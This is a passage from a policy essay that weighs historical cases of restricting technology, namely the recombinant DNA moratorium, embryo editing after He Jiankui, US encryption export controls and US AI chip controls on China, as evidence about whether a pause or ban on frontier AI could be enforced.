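About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Most agreed that research should resume under strict precautions, so the general halt lasted seven months. In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, issued detailed guidelines. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes four levels of laboratory security, from ordinary good practice to airlocks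 and showers on exit. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A few kinds of experiment remained forbidden. Within several years researchers found that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH relaxed the rules.

### Why the scientists obeyed

Many scientists protested against the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine says that all of them observed it. They had to give up little, because most genetic research could continue and nobody expected to wait for years, given the planned conference.

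The field was also small. Cobb writes that most molecular biologists took no part in the debate. The NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, so it could enforce its later guidelines by withholding money. Members of Congress and state and local legislators also proposed laws, but none passed.

Academic scientists also had little to gain from cheating in secret, because they make their reputations by publishing. In the inequality *g* > *p* × *c*, the gain from starting a few months early, *g*, was small, and the chance of detection, *p*, was close to 1 for anyone who wanted credit for the result.

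Even so, some scientists thought the drawbacks of caution were too great. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale warned at an earlier Asilomar meeting, in 1973, that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay the control of cancer. He thought scientists who believed in the goal of controlling cancer should accept some risk.

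The claim that everyone obeyed may also be too strong. Soviet weapons scientists tried to engineer pathogens that were harder to treat, which is close to the first type of experiment in Berg's letter, though it is unclear whether they did so during those seven months. Matthew Meselson, who later investigated the Sverdlovsk leak, was not at Asilomar. Cobb argues that he would have helped the participants understand the threat of biological weapons.

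Scientists found the rules harder to follow once there was money to make. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. Companies that took no NIH money did not have to follow the guidelines, although most said they would.

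### He Jiankui's edited babies

CRISPR-Cas9, introduced in 2012, made it much easier to change DNA at a chosen place. Editing an early embryo can change every cell in the resulting person, including eggs or sperm, so the person's descendants may inherit the changes.

In 2015 two groups of scientists called for restraint in leading journals. Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter, joined one of the groups. *Trust in Science* notes that the debate followed the earlier pattern of informal discussions, a published appeal and then a larger conference. That December the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos for pregnancies until the technique was safe enough and society broadly agreed to it. But they set no date, and nobody had the job of deciding when those conditions had been met.

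In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biologist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos that he had edited to resist HIV. A third child was born from another pregnancy. In his defense, He Jiankui cited a 2017 report by the US national academies, which had said that trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases under strict oversight. The report did not support his experiment, but its conditional standard was easier to misread than Berg's list of two forbidden types of experiment.

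China had guidelines against using edited embryos for pregnancies, and He Jiankui evaded them by deception. Investigators from Guangdong province found that he had forged an ethics approval. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV. Chinese rules barred them from fertility treatment, so he arranged for other people to take the blood tests in their place. Several American scientists had heard about his plans, and some had urged him to stop, but none made the plans public.

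Other scientists thought the work was poor as well as premature. He Jiankui had tried to imitate a natural mutation that removes 32 letters of DNA from a gene called CCR5. People who inherit two copies of this mutation are resistant to most strains of HIV. Neither twin had it. One had different changes in both copies of the gene, with unknown effects, and the other still had a normal copy and so was probably not resistant. The editing was also unnecessary, because doctors can wash sperm to prevent a father from passing on HIV. Kiran Musunuru, a geneticist at the University of Pennsylvania who examined the data for the Associated Press, called the experiment "unconscionable".

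Greater care would not have solved the main technical problem, which is that CRISPR often edits only some of an embryo's cells, leaving a mosaic of cells with different DNA. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that scientists can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so a good result from those cells does not show that the rest are healthy. According to Hunt's *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (2026), CRISPR can also cause large unintended changes, including the loss of a whole chromosome.

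In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. It also convicted two colleagues. China then made implanting edited embryos a specific crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

### What the restraint achieved

This is the selection effect in its simplest form. Careful scientists held back, and the first person to produce edited babies was one who forged documents. The other scientists' restraint may have encouraged him a little, because it meant he could still be first.

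But by late November 2026, the three children from He Jiankui's project were still the only ones publicly known to have been born from edited embryos. That is few for a technique that many fertility clinics could attempt with the help of a skilled biologist. The scientist Lucas Harrington estimated in 2024, as cited by Undark, that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars. In the United States alone, about 96,000 births in 2023 followed in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors combine eggs and sperm in a laboratory.

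No other would-be editor is known to have got as far. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos, first to prevent HIV and then inherited deafness. Russia's health ministry said this would be premature, and he is not known to have done it. MIT Technology Review (2019) reported on Bryan Bishop, a Bitcoin programmer who was working on a "designer baby" project. No birth from that project is known.

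Gene-edited babies could be born in secret. He Jiankui's experiment became known because he wanted recognition, but a private clinic serving rich parents might prefer silence. Still, hundreds of such births would be hard to hide, because any doctor, parent or former employee could reveal them.

If scientists had not held back, more of them would probably have tried to produce gene-edited babies with the tools of 2018, and some of the children might have inherited damaging mutations. Careful scientists could not have prevented all of these mutations, since they could not test every cell either. So the restraint probably reduced the total harm, even though the one known violator was worse than the average scientist.

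Holding back also harmed few families. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can use IVF and choose an unaffected embryo. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 inherited disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involved couples certain to pass a disorder to every embryo. But potentially thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa are certain to pass on sickle cell disease.

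### The companies and the search for permissive countries

Laws in 70 countries reflect the view that editing embryos for birth is too dangerous, according to Hunt. The American restriction is a rider of about 100 words that Congress has attached to spending bills every year for about a decade. It stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering a trial. Privately funded laboratory work remains legal, and several companies have started since 2024.

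One of them, Preventive, has raised about $30 million from backers including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Business Standard (2025). Harrington is a co-founder. *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* (Glazer, Long and Marcus, 2025) reported that the company was looking for places where embryo editing is allowed and that executives had privately spoken of an interested couple. The United Arab Emirates was one possible location, according to Undark. Preventive denied that it was trying to produce a baby and told NewsNation that it was doing only pre-clinical research.

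Another company, Bootstrap Bio, may have planned to start pregnancies in Honduras in 2026 or 2027, according to investor information described in *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*, from the watchdog group Center for Genetics and Society. Bootstrap Bio stopped operating in late 2025, and Manhattan Genomics has also closed. The group attributes both closures to money problems and internal conflict.

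Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, has since started Origin Genomics. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that the company tests gene editors in New York on stem cells from donated embryos, and that Tie hopes the results will persuade Congress to drop the rider. Origin says it will operate only in the United States. The law professor R. Alta Charo told NPR she fears "genome-editing tourism" to countries with looser rules.

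A related fertility treatment gives her good reason to worry. Three-person IVF combines the parents' DNA with a small amount from an egg donor, and can reduce the risk of some inherited diseases. The United States prohibits it, but an investigation by the health news site STAT found that clinics in countries without regulation now routinely offer it, according to a November 2026 summary by the Center for Genetics and Society. As far as anyone knows, embryo editing has not yet moved to such countries in the same way.

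In 2019 a group of scientists from seven countries called for a moratorium of perhaps five years. In May 2025 two professional societies and an industry group for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. According to Undark, they estimated in an editorial that it would take "much more than a decade" of research to understand the risks fully.

Better tools are weakening the safety argument. Base editing, a newer form of CRISPR, changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Amander Clark, a developmental biologist in Los Angeles, told Hunt that she thought editing human embryos was "a non-starter" six years ago, but that new experiments had made it a possible way to treat disease again. Undark reports that the Broad Institute, which licenses base editing, forbids licensees to use it for heritable changes. This gives a private organisation some control over the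 technique, but probably not over a clinic that ignores patents.

### Small laboratories and large data centres

The recombinant DNA case supports a short AI pause more than a ban. It suggests that competing researchers can stop together if the halt covers a few defined activities and has a date for review. It offers little evidence about whether they would keep to a halt for ten years. Some AI companies have voluntarily paused their own work for weeks, but AI companies would give up far more income in a halt than Berg's colleagues did.

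Embryo editing is better evidence about whether a long prohibition can hold when many people are able to do the prohibited work. The technique is cheap, yet almost nobody is known to have used it to produce a child, which counts against the argument that a ban is impractical. Frontier AI should be easier to police in one respect, because a frontier data centre is much larger than an embryo laboratory, which fits in a few rooms.

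But few people have had much reason to break the rule on embryos. Preventing disease offers a small market, and edited children would take twenty years to grow up, so they give no army an advantage. Preventive's $30 million is about a 300th of what Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter of 2026. A government that thought superintelligence would decide a war would have a much stronger motive to break a ban on AI than a biologist who wanted to be famous had to edit embryos.

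He Jiankui's violation also put only three children at risk, and the rule could still protect others afterwards. If someone violated an AI ban by building a superintelligence as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, everyone would be at risk, and the ban could not protect anyone afterwards.

Embryo editing would become a closer comparison to AI if companies could sell reliable improvements in intelligence or health. Max Berry, a biotech founder, told a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 that most people in the room wanted "a smarter baby", and that a well-funded group could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Intelligence depends on many genes, and experts quoted by Undark doubt that editing would raise it much. If they are wrong, far more parents and investors would have a reason to look for a country that allows editing.

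## US export controls on encryption and the growth of foreign suppliers

Editing an embryo takes a laboratory and a fertility clinic, but a programmer with an ordinary computer can write encryption software and send copies anywhere. From the 1970s to 2000, the US government tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad by restricting exports. Americans were free to develop and use it at home, so the policy was not a ban, but it is still the best evidence on whether a government can contain software and published knowledge.

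Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the US government, so it had an interest in keeping other countries' encryption weak.

### Pressure on researchers

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. The next year the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers planned a symposium with several important papers on cryptography. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes a letter warning the institute that it and the speakers might face prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. The writer, Joseph Meyer, worked for the NSA but gave only his home address.

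A Stanford lawyer advised Hellman's group that they could legally publish, and they did, according to *Keeping Secrets* (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Academies, 1996) recounts that the NSA imposed a secrecy order on a University of Wisconsin professor's patent application but withdrew it after protests. The NSA then sought legal power over cryptographic research but got only a voluntary scheme in which researchers could send it their papers before publication.

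Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British equivalent of the NSA, had invented public-key encryption a few years before American academics did. The British government kept this secret until 1997, but that did not stop the academics from inventing it independently.

### Limits on key length

The US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. Before 1996, the licence requirement covered products with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*.

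A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys that an attacker may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a computer testing a million a second can try them all in 13 days. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second. The table shows how long each of these two machines would take to try every key.

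| Key length | Possible keys | At a million a second | At 90 billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 13 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2,300 years | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²⁵ years | 10²⁰ years |

In December 1996 the Clinton administration moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export list, through the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). Companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they submitted plans to develop key recovery, which would let the authorities obtain a user's key. Less than two years later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

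Exporters kept pressing for a higher limit on key length because faster computers made short keys useless to honest customers. A compute cap, by contrast, has to fall over time to stay effective.

### PGP and the Bernstein case

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) for encrypting email and files. He rushed the release because the Senate was considering a bill that urged makers of communications equipment to let the government read messages. Somebody posted PGP on the internet, and copies soon reached other countries.

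The US Customs Service began a criminal investigation in 1993 into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then, a conviction could not have removed PGP from foreign computers. In 1992 volunteers, some of them outside the United States, had released an improved version that used IDEA, a 128-bit cipher developed in Switzerland. The government did not apply its export rules for software to printed books, so Zimmermann's supporters also published the program on paper. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the pages of a later version and turned them back into working software.

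Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court in February 1995. He argued that making him register an encryption algorithm as if it were a weapon violated his right to free speech. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled, for the first time, that source code (the form of a program that people write and read) counts as speech. She later found that both the old rules and the Commerce Department's replacements unlawfully restrained publication.

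An appeals court agreed with Patel in May 1999. The legal site Internet Library reports that one of the two judges in the majority saw merit in the dissenting view that source code is often not expressive. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew its decision so that it could rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. In 2003 Patel ruled against Bernstein because he no longer had standing to sue. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the US constitution protects source code as speech, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

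### Counting the foreign suppliers

While lawyers argued over the controls, foreign companies were selling encryption products that American companies could not export. The most detailed count is in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), which updated a survey that had run from 1993 to 1997. Over three weeks, a team led from George Washington University posted a request for information on newsgroups and mailing lists, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web, where they found most of the new products.

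| | December 1997 | May 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign encryption products | 656 | 805 |
| Countries making them | 29 | 35 |
| Foreign companies making or distributing them | 474 | 512 |

At least 167 of the 805 products used strong ciphers, meaning they supported keys longer than 56 bits. Britain made 139 products and Germany 104. Japan's total had risen from 6 to 18, and Estonia, Iceland, the Isle of Man, Romania, South Korea and Turkey had joined the list of producers. Hoffman and colleagues judged that foreign products were on average about as good as American ones.

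Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. Two of the survey's five authors worked for Network Associates, which then owned PGP and would gain from freer exports. These interests are a reason to treat their judgement of quality with caution, but they matter less for the count, because the authors published a list of the products that anyone could check.

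It is harder to know how much of the growth the controls caused. The internet was expanding quickly, and foreign companies would have written some encryption software anyway. Some of the 149 additional products may also have existed before 1997 without anyone noticing them. The survey counted products rather than sales, and a 1996 government study found that American software still dominated world markets.

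The histories of individual companies are better evidence that the export controls caused foreign suppliers to grow. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, got into internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could obtain in American browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European market, according to a US presidential advisory subcommittee. Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold software that raised the 40-bit encryption of exported browsers to 128 bits. Cybernetica, in Estonia, advertised "long keys and no backdoors".

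The American rules also drove work abroad. RSA Security, a leading American encryption company, hired foreign developers because importing strong encryption was easier than exporting it, as the cryptographer Matthew Green recounts in *Attack of the week* (2015).

### The end of the controls

In September 1999 the White House announced that it would largely drop the limits, and the new rule took effect on 14 January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption with keys of any length to foreign individuals and businesses, usually after a technical review. Sales to foreign governments still needed a licence unless the product was widely available at retail. Programmers could publish open-source encryption code online if they told the bureau where it was. Embargoes remained on seven states, including Iran and North Korea,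 but they could do little to stop people there from downloading the published code.

The controls probably delayed the spread of strong encryption by some years, because most people use whatever comes with their browser or operating system. But the delay mainly affected ordinary users. A bank customer in Paris was likely to have a 40-bit browser, while a criminal or spy with something to hide could take the trouble to install PGP. This selection effect among users was the kind Kurzweil feared, although nobody has measured how many criminals chose strong encryption while law-abiding people went without.

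### FREAK and Logjam

The controls also did damage that nobody noticed for fifteen years. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two agree on which encryption to use. Netscape's engineers designed this procedure in the 1990s and deliberately included weak options so that American websites could also serve people with browsers made for export. Many websites accepted these options long after the law stopped requiring them.

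In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which used the old options against modern browsers. It worked as follows.

1. The attacker intercepts a browser's request for normal encryption and changes it into a request for the export version.
2. The website replies with a weak 512-bit key for RSA, a widely used encryption method.
3. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key even though it never asked for one.
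4. The attacker breaks the key and reads or alters everything that passes between the browser and the website.

A 512-bit RSA key is weak despite its length because an attacker can break it by factoring a large number, without trying every key. Researchers did this in about seven and a half hours with $104 of rented computing. Many websites kept the same weak key until their server restarted, so breaking it once could expose every connection the attacker intercepted while that key was in use. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website.

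Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) reported that 36.7 per cent of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trust were vulnerable on the day the attack was announced. Website operators soon cut this to 6.5 per cent by turning off weak encryption options.

Two months later, researchers disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie and Hellman's method for agreeing on a key. This time the flaw was in the protocol itself, so even a browser without bugs was vulnerable. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) reports that the flaw affected 8.4 per cent of secure sites among the million most popular domains, and that 92 per cent of those vulnerable sites used one of two prime numbers. After a week of calculation for each prime, the team could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

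No large criminal attack using either flaw is publicly known. Even so, *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) concluded that the export rules had weakened the design enough to harm people who used modern encryption. A rule requiring a remote shutdown switch in every AI chip might create this kind of flaw, if attackers learned to operate the switch. A ban on training large models would not, because it would not require anyone to weaken a product.

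### Where the work went

Forbidden work can move to people much like those who gave it up, or to more dangerous people. Encryption mostly moved to the first group. Britain, Germany, Canada, Australia, Switzerland, Sweden, the Netherlands and Israel made almost three-quarters of the foreign products. Russia and Iran were also among the 35 supplier countries, but neither was a leading supplier. Data Fellows, a Finnish company, sold to NASA and the US Air Force, and Utimaco, a German one, supplied the Belgian police.

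These companies broke no American law. In the inequality *g* > *p* × *c*, their penalty, *c*, was zero, and the American limits increased their gain, *g*, by holding back their strongest competitors. The case is therefore strong evidence that a ban by one country alone moves commercial work abroad, but much weaker evidence about a ban that the other main producing countries also enforce. Most of those countries had some export controls, but several had looser ones than the United States.

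If an American ban on AI had the same result, the work would go to ordinary foreign companies, many of them perhaps as careful as the American ones. This would be like replacing the cautious developer in the earlier example with an equally cautious one. The ban would achieve little, but it would not raise the danger much either. This is less reassuring for AI because the companies best placed to take over the work are in China, the country that supporters of the selection argument worry about most.

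### Published code and published models

An open-weight model spreads the way PGP did, and prosecuting its developer would not remove the copies already made. But a large model is harder to run than PGP, which worked on an ordinary home computer in 1991. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so just holding it in memory requires 13 H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. A company or a well-funded criminal group can buy or rent that many, and smaller models need far fewer.

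A US court might also treat a ban on publishing parameters as a restraint on speech, as Patel did with source code. The free-speech argument would probably be weaker than Bernstein's, because programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but they can learn almost nothing from reading a list of a trillion numbers. A limit on training runs would be easier to defend than a limit on publication, because it would regulate how developers use their chips.

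The comparison with encryption fails for producing the next AI model. Zimmermann wrote PGP largely by himself, and a company in Estonia could build a competing product from published mathematics. Somebody who reads a paper on how to train a model like Astra still needs a huge data centre. The US government had no scarce input to withhold from foreign programmers, but a government that restricts AI can try to withhold chips.

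That advantage shrinks as algorithms improve, and it does little to stop ideas from spreading. The NSA's experience with Diffie and Hellman suggests that a government would struggle to stop researchers in every country from publishing better training methods.

The failure of the encryption controls also did little harm to the US government, which could therefore give up on them. The National Academies committee had concluded in 1996 that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed its disadvantages, and much of the internet economy now depends on it. If officials had believed that one foreign copy of PGP might kill everyone, they would presumably have tried much harder to contain it, but there is little reason to think they would have succeeded once the code was public.

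## US controls on AI chips since 2022

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips out of China. This is the only large attempt so far to deny a country the means of building frontier AI, so it is the best evidence on whether governments can control the hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. Under an earlier name, it also ran the encryption controls in the 1990s.

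### Why the controls target chips

The US uses the controls to hold back Chinese AI, and chips are the easiest thing to restrict because so few companies design or make them. Nvidia, an American company, once had about 95 per cent of China's market for advanced chips, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, but it must follow the rules because US law also covers chips made abroad with American technology.

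Foreign customers who could not buy American encryption in 1999 could turn to more than 500 other companies, while a Chinese AI developer in 2022 had no comparable foreign supplier of chips beyond the reach of American law. China could try to make its own chips, but BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, explains that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have restricted exports of the machines it would need.

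### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 rule required a licence to sell China chips that combined high processing speed with fast links to other chips. Large training runs need both. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower links, which it could sell to China without a licence. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts 790,000 of these chips in China. In October 2023 BIS stopped using link speed as a test, which brought both chips under the controls, and extended the licence requirement to more countries to keep buyers there from passing chips on to China.

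Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 per cent of an H100's processing speed but plenty of fast memory, so it is much better for inference than for training. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal to about 220,000 H100s in computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

American policy changed direction several times in 2025. In January the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. In April the Trump administration required a licence for the H20. In May it said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and in July it let H20 sales resume. The Chinese government then restricted H20 imports.

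In December 2025, after meeting Chinese president Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* (Tom's Hardware) reports that officials had come to fear that refusing all sales would speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that the conditions included testing in the US, a 25 per cent tariff, and a limit on shipments to China of half the number sold to American customers for use in the US.

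By May 2026 the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had delivered none. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, still described the number shipped as "very few" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The Chinese government was now holding up the imports. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, although several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. Later that month Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, and gave no reason.

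Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, especially Malaysia. BIS had advised that its rules did not cover selling computing power as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that renting supplied about 24 per cent of China's AI compute, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

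Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence to give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power from controlled chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s, roughly enough to train a model like DeepSeek-R1 but far too few for one on Astra's scale. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence or drop them.

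The rule exempts computing that companies use to recommend products or videos. Some of the largest Chinese customers, including Alibaba and TikTok's owner ByteDance, do this and train advanced models. BIS will therefore have to judge what a customer is using the chips for, a difficulty that Biopreparat exploited.

### How many chips smugglers moved

Smugglers have mostly used intermediaries and shell companies in third countries, which buy chips legally and pass them on. Epoch AI estimates with 90 per cent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China this way by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, which is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

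Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. The first estimate starts with indictments and news reports about chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains. These add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for most of them. US prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could list only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies sending chips to China, but the United States put it on a trade blacklist in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*.

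Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters more. If 150,000 of the missing chips reached China, and investigators and reporters detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 600,000. If they detect a tenth, it is 1.5 million, and if they detect four-fifths, it is below 190,000. Epoch AI's central estimate of the detection rate is about a quarter, but that is partly a guess based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

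The second estimate starts with the market for smuggled chips inside China, where selling them is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. This method gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first.

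The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) had already estimated smuggling in 2024, and an analyst at ChinaTalk had extended its figures to 2025. The table, based on Epoch AI's comparison, shows the three estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total for both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
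| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's figures are higher mainly because it assumes that smugglers moved more of the newer, faster chips. The estimates are closer for the number of chips smuggled in 2024. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of 140,000, and Epoch AI gives 169,000. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. Epoch AI borrowed much of its dealer model from CNAS, and ChinaTalk built its total on the CNAS figure for 2024. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

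### The effect on Chinese developers

China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI compute, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which counts smuggled and rented chips. Harithas projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million, not counting smuggled ones. The American chips were also better on average.

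But a national total matters less than the number of chips one developer can gather. Harithas thought China could already gather 100,000, as many as the largest American training runs then used. He expected the controls to have more effect later, when a frontier run might need millions of chips and a developer could no longer rely on a mixture of smuggled, weakened and Chinese-made chips.

Prices suggest that Chinese developers are now short of chips. In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which suggests there was no serious shortage then. By the end of October 2026, according to CNA, dealers in China were asking more than $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is over $110,000 a chip, compared with the draft treaty paper's 2025 price of about $31,000 for an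 H100. Prices rose partly because Beijing was holding back the H200s in Hong Kong.

The controls' effect on Chinese models is harder to determine, because nobody knows whether their average lag of seven months would have been shorter without the controls. But Chinese developers still depended on foreign chips. CNAS found that of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two had been trained on Chinese chips.

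### What DeepSeek's models show

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to the best American models on many reasoning tests. Many commentators took it as proof that the controls had failed. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which it reported training with 2,048 H800 chips. It estimated that V3's final training run would have cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, excluding earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips.

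Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rule. If DeepSeek's account is complete, V3 shows what a good team could do with chips that rule allowed, but it is much weaker evidence about the stricter rules of 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

DeepSeek also saved compute through better engineering. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), so each step of training takes far fewer operations. BOFIT describes Chinese companies responding to the restrictions with such innovations, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) says the shortage of chips probably encouraged many of them. That may be true, but American companies also have good reason to save compute, since it is their largest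 expense.

DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them too, and on many more chips than DeepSeek had. Efficient training therefore doesn't necessarily help the side with less hardware catch up. It is a bigger problem for a cap on compute, because better algorithms let developers do more within the cap. If scarcity makes researchers more efficient, a ban that made chips scarce could speed up some of the progress that weakens the ban.

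### China's own chips

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. In 2022 it surprised many experts by making 7-nanometre-class chips with older machines, which need several passes to print a fine pattern. The extra passes take time and add chances for error, so the chips cost more and fewer of them work.

Huawei, which designs China's best-known AI chips, has not caught up with Nvidia. In June 2026 David Feith of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, wrote that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that Huawei's newest chip still lagged Nvidia's H100 from 2022. He cited Institute for Progress estimates that Huawei would produce 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Feith supports strict controls, but CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026*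 (2026) also finds that Chinese production is improving but short of chip-printing machines and memory.

Even so, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese chips now dominate the Chinese market. This is compatible with Feith's figures, because a company can lead a market that is short of chips without making many. Huawei is also reportedly testing a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine and aiming to mass-produce chips with it in 2027. If it succeeded, the controls would be much less effective, but ASML needed decades to make such machines work reliably.

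### Whether the controls worked

Critics say the controls can be circumvented and have helped to create a rival industry. The Institute for Progress estimates that renting and smuggling together supplied almost half of China's AI compute in 2026. CNAS calculated that the profits from three reported smuggling cases were probably more than double BIS's annual spending on enforcement. Even universities under specific restrictions have bought chips, according to Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*.

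The controls also gave Chinese chipmakers customers who might never have chosen them if Nvidia's best chips had still been available. The Chinese government had wanted China to make its own chips long before 2022, so it would have funded some of the chipmakers' growth anyway. But its refusal to let in most of the H200s suggests that the controls made it more determined, and that relaxing them later did not reverse this.

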